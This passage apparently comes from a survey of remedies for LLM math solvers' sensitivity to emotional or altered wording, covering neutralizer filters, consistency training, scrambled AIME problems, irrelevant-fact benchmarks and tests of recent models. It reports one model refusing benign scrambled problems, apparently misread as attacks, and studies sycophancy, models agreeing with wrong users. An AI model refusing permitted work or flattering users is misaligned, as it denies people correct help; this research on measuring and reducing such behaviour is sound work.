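Reading the question twice achieved over 40 percent of ReQueR's average gain. It leaves the user's wording unchanged, so it can't lose a condition from the message, and it needs no training or second model. Nobody has tried it on emotional questions. If emotional wording hurts accuracy by making solvers overlook facts, a second reading might recover some of them, so it is an obvious baseline for any future test of a neutralizer.

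Like the rewriter in *Rewrite What Matters*, ReQueR led to shorter answers, by 5 to 17 percent for two large solvers. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B's answers averaged 797 tokens instead of 886.

### Training the solver on difficult wording

The remedies so far leave the solver unchanged. A developer with access to its weights can instead train it to handle the wording it will receive, so that it can answer each question as the user wrote it, without an extra step.

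One remedy is to train models on problems that contain distractions. *Cutting Through the Noise* used a language model to add irrelevant quantities to school arithmetic problems, which lowered models' performance by an average of about 26 percent in relative terms. Fine-tuning Qwen-2 and Mistral models on such problems improved their performance on them by about 8 percent. An earlier version, *Investigating the Robustness of LLMs on Math Word Problems* (2024), describes the training solutions, which identify the irrelevant quantities and then use only the rest. But similar additions to GSM8K still reduced performance by up to 24 percent.

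A filter can also be used during training. In *Less Noise, More Voice*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a solver often fails because of a few words or word fragments that make up less than 5 percent of the prompt. Removing them during reinforcement learning raised accuracy by more than 20 percent on prompts where every earlier attempt had failed. They then used the successful attempts to train the solver on the original, noisy prompts. They report that average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks improved by 3.88 percent. After this training, the user's questions don't need to be filtered.

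The same approach might work with a neutralizer. It would rewrite an emotionally worded problem in neutral language, the solver would solve the neutral version, and training would pair that solution with the original wording. Any faulty rewrites would occur before release, when researchers have time to look for them, rather than during a conversation with a user.

### Consistency training

Consistency training goes further in this direction by teaching a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the plain one. At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The output-based version works as follows:

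1. The model answers a plain multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option.
3. They fine-tune the model to give its own earlier answer to the altered question.

The solver supplies the model answers, so no one has to write them. The table shows, as percentages, how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion and how accurately it answered ordinary MMLU questions, before and after training.

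| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 89.1 |

Every model became more resistant, and its ordinary accuracy stayed about level, which isn't guaranteed with a filter that rewrites plain questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the least, but it also had the least room to improve. Training Gemini on its own answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers instead used answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4 percent.

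Irpan and colleagues also trained the model to have matching internal activations on the two prompts, which reduced sycophancy about as well overall. Before training, they tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B. As the model read a question containing a wrong suggestion, they replaced its activations with those from the plain question, and it resisted the suggestion 86 percent of the time instead of 49. This is causal evidence, which TEMPER's measurements of hidden states don't provide, but it is about sycophancy rather than emotion. In a follow-up, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) reduced sycophancy more than the output-based method did by matching either the model's attention patterns or the activations in another part of each layer.

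TEMPER's data would suit this kind of training, with the original problem as the plain prompt and the emotional version as the altered one. Two of its weaknesses would carry over, however. The method assumes that the model already responds well to the plain prompt. If a solver gets the original wrong, training will teach it to make the same mistake in six tones. (In the same vein, Gautam and colleagues cite a finding that consistency training can reinforce misalignment a model already has.)

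The other weakness is that the two versions must mean the same thing. If the solver learns to answer 1 when Emily's score has "a brief surge to 33 points", it learns to ignore the sentence's meaning. Irpan and colleagues similarly worry that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text may ignore too much.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) shows how a model can be consistent without being accurate. Choi fine-tuned three small models to restate a multiple-choice question in other words and check that they would still choose the same option. He then measured accuracy on each of three wordings of every question and calculated the standard deviation, which is 0 when a model does equally well on all three, even if it always gets the question wrong.

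Consistency and accuracy each improved in five of six comparisons across three models and two kinds of question. The exception for accuracy was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where accuracy fell from 73.8 to 68.5 percent even though the model became more consistent, with its average standard deviation falling from about 0.26 to 0.20. Choi calls this decline minor, but at 5.3 points it is larger than the drop emotional wording caused in TEMPER when the same model reasoned step by step.

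Part of Llama's improvement in consistency may also come from how Choi chose the questions. He kept only those that Llama had answered reliably under some wordings but not others. Almost any change to the model would make it more consistent on those questions. The other two models, which he did not use to select questions, improved less on average.

Special training may not be necessary. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each mathematics problem and sixteen attempts at each paraphrase. The base version of Qwen3-4B, before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, solved all three paraphrases for 26 percent of the problems, while the fully trained version did so for 84 percent. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 33 to 87 percent. For DSMath-7B, however, the share was 21 percent before its reinforcement learning stage and 20 percent after.

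These figures suggest that ordinary improvements in training can remove much of the sensitivity to wording, and a developer gets those improvements by switching to a newer solver. The figures don't show that the models are reliable, because requiring only one success in sixteen attempts is a generous standard.

### Access, cost and evidence

The table compares what each remedy requires and where researchers have tested it.

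| Remedy | Access to the solver | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore emotion | Text only | A sentence per question | Emotional problems, eight solvers: loss smaller for two, larger for five |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Text only | Longer answers | Emotional problems, twelve open-source solvers: gains of 3 to 7 points |
| Neutralizer | Text only | About 16 hours on one A100 to train, plus the paired texts and a rewrite per question | Emotional problems, the same twelve solvers: gains of 4 to 5 points |
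| Solver cleans its own input | Text only if prompted, weights if trained | A rewrite per question | Opinions, irrelevant sentences and messy arithmetic |
| ReQueR | Text only | Reinforcement learning, then a rewrite per question | Ordinary benchmarks, nine solvers: gains of 1.7 to 7.2 points |
| Training on difficult wording | Weights | Training for each solver, nothing extra per question | Arithmetic with irrelevant quantities |
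| Consistency training | Weights | Training for each solver, nothing extra per question | Sycophancy, five models: gains of 3 to 13 points |

Only the first three remedies have results on TEMPER's emotional problems. None of these studies compares a neutralizer with self-cleaning, ReQueR or a retrained solver on the same emotional questions. The gains in the table are not comparable across rows because each study started from a different level of accuracy and the causes of the lost accuracy differ, such as a user's wrong suggestion or disgust in the prompt.

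For a developer who can retrain the solver, consistency training looks the most promising of the untested options. It leaves the user's message intact, needs no correct answers, and has worked on a related problem without reducing ordinary accuracy much. For everyone else, chain-of-thought prompting is the natural place to start, because it needs no second model and is already known to help on emotional questions.

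For the weakest solvers, the neutralizer isn't worth running. On emotional GSM8K problems, neutralization raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 64.5 to 71.5 percent without chain-of-thought prompting. Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which the neutralizer is built, answered 78.5 percent of the same problems correctly without neutralization. Anyone who can run the neutralizer can use that model as the solver instead and get more correct answers with one fewer step. Llama-3.1-8B also outperforms Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B when those models are given neutralized prompts.

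A neutralizer makes more sense in front of a solver at least as capable as the model it is built on. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B itself gained 4.1 points and Gemma-2-27B gained 2.8, but Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B each gained less than 1. For arithmetic, an 8-billion-parameter neutralizer is therefore worth running only with a fairly narrow range of mid-sized solvers. The range is wider for ARC-Challenge, where the two large solvers still gained 3.4 and 3.7 points.

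## Does normalizing the input cure brittle reasoning?

TEMPER's results support the claim that small and mid-sized solvers are more reliable on emotional questions with the filter than without it. They can't show that the solver itself now reasons more robustly and is less affected by wording, because the solver hasn't changed. If the disgust version of the Elvis problem reaches Qwen-2.5-3B without passing through the neutralizer, the model will still answer 234.

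Let f again stand for the solver, and let n now stand for the neutralizer, so that the user gets f(n(x)).

### When does a filter guarantee the same answer?

Suppose x₁ is a calm version of a problem and x₂ an angry one. If the rewriter n turns both into exactly the same text, the solver f receives the same input twice and, unless it samples at random, must give the same answer both times, however badly it handles angry prompts. If the two rewrites differ by even one word, the answers are no longer guaranteed to match, and whether they do depends on f.

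*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes the same arrangement for symmetries such as rotation. One function maps every member of a family of inputs to a single standard member, and a second function makes the prediction. The combination treats the whole family alike, whatever the second function is. For example, a program could turn every photograph upright before passing it to a classifier. The system would recognize a cat at any angle, though the classifier alone might fail on an upside-down cat.

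TEMPER's neutralizer can produce different neutral texts from different emotional versions of the same problem. In one GSM8K problem, Tom "buys a bedroom set for $3000". In the sad version he spends "his entire savings", and the neutral version made from it still mentions "his savings" and a "debt". A neutral version made from a joyful rewrite would be unlikely to mention either. The neutralizer also samples its words, so the same message sent twice can reach the solver in two forms. This can cause inconsistent answers even from a solver that always picks the most probable word, which would otherwise answer a repeated question the same way. Turning off sampling in the neutralizer would fix this inconsistency, but the neutral texts made from different emotional versions would still differ.

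A normalizer that maps every version of a prompt to one text also needs to keep prompts with different meanings distinct. *Robust Encodings* (2020), which describes a defence against typing errors, separates these two goals. Stability means that a sentence and all its misspelt versions get the same encoding. Fidelity means that a model reading the encodings is still accurate, which requires different sentences to stay distinct. The goals compete, because a function that gives every sentence the same encoding is perfectly stable but leaves the model unable to tell sentences apart. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes the same point in terms of distance. An encoding should move only a little under the worst harmless edit, but a lot under even the mildest edit that changes the meaning.

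In the problem about Emily's game, rewriting the "brief surge to 33 points" as 33 points scored restored the benchmark's answer. But a user who meant that the total rose to 33 would have got the answer to a different question, because the neutralizer treated two texts with different meanings as the same.

A stronger neutralizer could reduce each problem to its equations. Every faithful version of the Elvis problem would then become (8 − 5) × 18, whatever its tone. But a model that can write this expression has already done the reasoning, leaving only arithmetic for the solver. The neutralizer is also a language model and sensitive to wording itself, so the brittleness may just move from the solver to the neutralizer.

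### Names and number formats

Many changes that cause models to make mistakes have nothing to do with tone. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed how numbers were written, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model got the original right and the variant wrong. The table shows flips as a percentage of all pairs.

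| Solver | Names changed | Number format changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 28.8 |

These rates are surprisingly high. Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63.1 percent of the original problems to flip from right to wrong on that share of the number pairs. In TEMPER, a later version of the same model solved only 56 to 61 percent of the original GSM8K problems. Mistral would therefore have had to lose almost every correct answer when "$5" became "5 dollars". When Faghih and colleagues had whole questions reworded, Llama-3.1-8B went from right to wrong on only about 6 percent of problems.

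Scoring may explain part of this. The models had to write the final answer after a marker, and a model that has just read "5 dollars" may write "54 dollars" where the scoring program looks for "54". Han and colleagues don't report checking for this, and they don't give accuracy on the original prompts or count answers that changed from wrong to right. The results are good evidence that small edits change answers in models of this size, but the percentages are doubtful.

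A short program could remove both kinds of change completely by replacing the names in each problem with names from a fixed list, in order of appearance, and writing every amount of money in one format. All variants of a problem would then become the same text, which TEMPER's neutralizer can't guarantee. But if the program always wrote "5 dollars" and the solver does handle that format badly, its answers would be consistent but more often wrong.

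These edits are outside the scope of a tone filter, because "5 dollars" is already neutral. Plain formatting is neutral too, but in *Brittlebench* (2026), padding the prompt made Qwen-32B's GSM8K results unstable, while Llama-3.3-70B was comparatively robust.

### Scrambled questions

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made much harsher changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. They altered the problems in 13 ways. Some reverse the order of the words, so that "Let p be the least prime" becomes "prime least the be p Let". Others write the text in a zigzag across a grid, mix it letter by letter with a second problem, or put "not not" before adjectives and numbers. Where the text needs decoding, the prompt includes the rule and an instruction to restore the problem before solving it.

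Open models lost up to 54 percent accuracy on average across the 13 changes. Nemotron-7B lost 53 percent and Qwen3-30B lost 47 percent, while GPT-5.4 lost only 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

Even strong models' accuracy depends on how the problems are laid out. Gemini solved 99 percent of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65 percent when it ran up and down the columns. With the same change, Qwen3 fell from 16 percent to about 1 percent.

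These perturbations suit a rewriter best. The researchers wrote a script to reverse each transformation and checked that it recovered the original problem exactly. If the right script ran first, every solver would receive the original text and score as it does on ordinary AIME problems, but Qwen3 would still be unable to read down a column. GPT-5.4 can usually unscramble the text without a script.

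The script has to match the scrambling, since a program that reverses word order would scramble a normal question. A tone neutralizer probably wouldn't help, because its training pairs contain nothing like a zigzag grid and its 8-billion-parameter base model is smaller than some of the reasoning models that scored zero on the hardest transformations.

Failing to unscramble a text may also not count as brittle reasoning, since a solver can be good at mathematics but bad at reading columns. Golikov and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without scrambling. They put several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem when others came before it. In the models whose attention they measured, the middle and later layers gave 10 to 16.5 percent of their attention to the earlier problems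 and solutions while the model was solving the last one.

A filter could split such a message into separate prompts, but much of the distracting text is the solver's own working, which it writes after the filter has finished. If a solver loses track in the same way during one long problem, rewriting the question cannot remove the cause.

### Facts that don't matter

Irrelevant facts are harder to filter out than scrambled letters. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, GSM-DC, to control exactly how many irrelevant facts each problem contains. Each problem starts as a graph whose points are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. One path through the graph leads to the answer. The researchers add quantities off that path, then turn the whole graph into sentences.

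One problem asks how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. The answer depends on the number of Zion Markets in the Science Park, which depends on the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Arts Campus. The problem also gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which doesn't affect the answer, though nothing in the style of that sentence shows that it is irrelevant.

On five-step problems, increasing the number of irrelevant facts from one to fifteen lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43 to 19 percent and GPT-4.1's from 26 to 2 percent. The scores are low partly because a solution counts only if every step is correct. Final-answer accuracy fell less. Both models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier models.

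A rewriter could in principle delete every irrelevant fact from a GSM-DC problem, but to do so reliably it would first have to trace back from the question to find which facts the answer depends on. That is most of the work of solving the problem, so the rewriter might as well answer it. Weston and Sukhbaatar's rewriter had an easier task, because the sentence it had to remove was about Max's books and the question was about candy.

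TEMPER's neutralizer would also be the wrong tool because its safeguards require it to keep every number. If it deleted the Engineering Campus sentence, the automatic check would reject the rewrite. This rule keeps the neutralizer from losing facts when it rewrites an angry question, but it also keeps it from removing distractions.

Changing the model's training works better here than rewriting the prompt. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on problems with many irrelevant facts. It then scored 78 percent on problems with distractions, compared with 36 percent after training on clean problems. Its score on clean problems stayed at 82 percent. These figures are for problems of up to 15 steps, the longest in its training data. On longer problems, it scored below 20 percent with or without distractions.

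### How consistent are the newest models?

Most of these experiments used solvers that are now old or small. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that people find easy. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in each family test the same skill with different names, order or details. Each model answered each question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

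The table shows the five best models, in percent. The last two columns give the 16-in-a-row score for two of the four categories.

| Model | Single try | 16 in a row | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
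| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |

The five average 97 percent on a single try and 86 percent on the stricter measure. Some drop is inevitable when all 16 answers must be right. If errors fell at random, a model with 97 percent accuracy would get all 16 right only about 61 percent of the time. The actual average is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions.

Much of the remaining unreliability comes from misreading images, which rewording the prompt won't fix. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image, and 73 percent of the wrong answers across all 18 models were errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects. The nine best models scored 83 to 97 percent on text-only question families and 64 to 89 percent on those with images.

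The rest isn't all due to wording either. Averaged over the models, about half the shortfall comes from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, even though the wording stayed the same. The other half comes from questions it failed every time.

Some of the results do look like brittleness, though. When one of the twelve best models made any error in a family, it missed only one of the four questions 61 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with few errors on the other three questions. But unlike TEMPER's variants, these can have different correct answers, so one may be harder than the others. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on everyday questions. People who tried one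 question from each family, without tools, got 91 percent right.

A rewriter could make one kind of error worse. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with an altered condition. A rewriter trained to write standard school problems might change the riddle back to its usual form, so the solver would never receive the altered condition.

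### Is a filter a cure or a cover?

The case for a filter is that users need right answers and have little reason to care which part of the system produces them. A spelling corrector is useful even though it doesn't make readers better at deciphering misspelt words. Similarly, the 5 points that the open-source solvers regain on ARC-Challenge are just as useful to a student if the solvers are still brittle.

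Repairing the solver can also be difficult. Han and colleagues tried to fix the flips they had found, either by adjusting the models' hidden states or by retraining a few layers. Their best method recovered 12 percent of the flips for Llama-3-8B, 7 percent for Qwen and 5 percent for Mistral.

However, the comparison with spelling is a little too favorable to neutralizers. A misspelt word usually has one correct spelling, so a good corrector turns "recieve" and "receeve" into the same word, but an angry question has many acceptable neutral versions, and the neutralizer has to select one.

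The main objection is that a filter can hide the solver's weakness from testers. Someone who sends angry questions to the finished product and sees good answers may conclude that the solver handles anger well. The developer might then use the same solver to summarize customers' complaints, which reach it as documents and never pass through the filter. An angry email found by a search tool could also reach the solver unfiltered.

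A filter may also hide a more general weakness in the solver. If disgust in a question lowers accuracy by making the solver overlook facts, the solver may overlook facts in other cluttered text too. Emotional questions could reveal this problem, but only if the solver is tested without the filter. Nobody has checked whether the solvers that lose the most accuracy to emotional wording are also the most easily distracted by irrelevant facts, so the link is only plausible.

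Finally, a trained filter may not work on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. The "gross but neutral" rewrites would be a good test because they lower accuracy without using any emotion words. Dokme and colleagues don't report whether their neutralizer restores the lost accuracy on these rewrites. It might leave the decay and grime in place, since the narrator's voice is already flat.

Both sides of this dispute can be right, because the defence is about the rewriting filter and the solver together, while the objection is about the solver alone. The filter is misleading only when someone presents the combined results as evidence about the solver.

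### Testing the solver and the combination separately

A full evaluation must test the solver alone and the solver with the rewriter, each on plain and emotional questions. TEMPER reports three of these four measurements. The table shows the averages for the twelve open-source solvers on GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting.

| Questions | Solver alone, f(x) | With neutralizer, f(n(x)) |
|---|---|---|
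| Original | 78.6 | not measured |
| Emotional | 73.5 | 77.4 |

The solver's sensitivity to tone is the difference within the first column, 5.1 points. The sensitivity of the filter and solver together is the difference within the second column, which is unknown. It isn't 78.6 − 77.4, because the filter would rewrite the calm questions too. If neutralizing the calm questions lowered accuracy on them to 77.6 percent, the combination would lose only 0.2 points to emotion but would still do worse on calm questions than the solver alone.

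Averages also don't show how consistent each system is on a given problem. The frontier solvers got 94.2 percent of the emotional GSM8K versions right, or all but about 139 of 2,400. A solver would get all six versions right for 65 percent of the 400 problems if those errors fell on 139 different problems, and for 94 percent if they fell on the same 23 or so. After neutralization, the possible range is 70 to 95 percent. The published averages can't narrow either range, but the researchers could calculate the actual figures before and after neutralization from the answers they already have. That would show whether the filter makes a solver more consistent across the six versions or only improves its average.

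All of these tests use questions written without the filter in mind. Someone who knows how a filter behaves could look for wordings it handles badly, and an average recovery rate puts no limit on how often they would succeed. Nobody has tested TEMPER's neutralizer on questions chosen this way.
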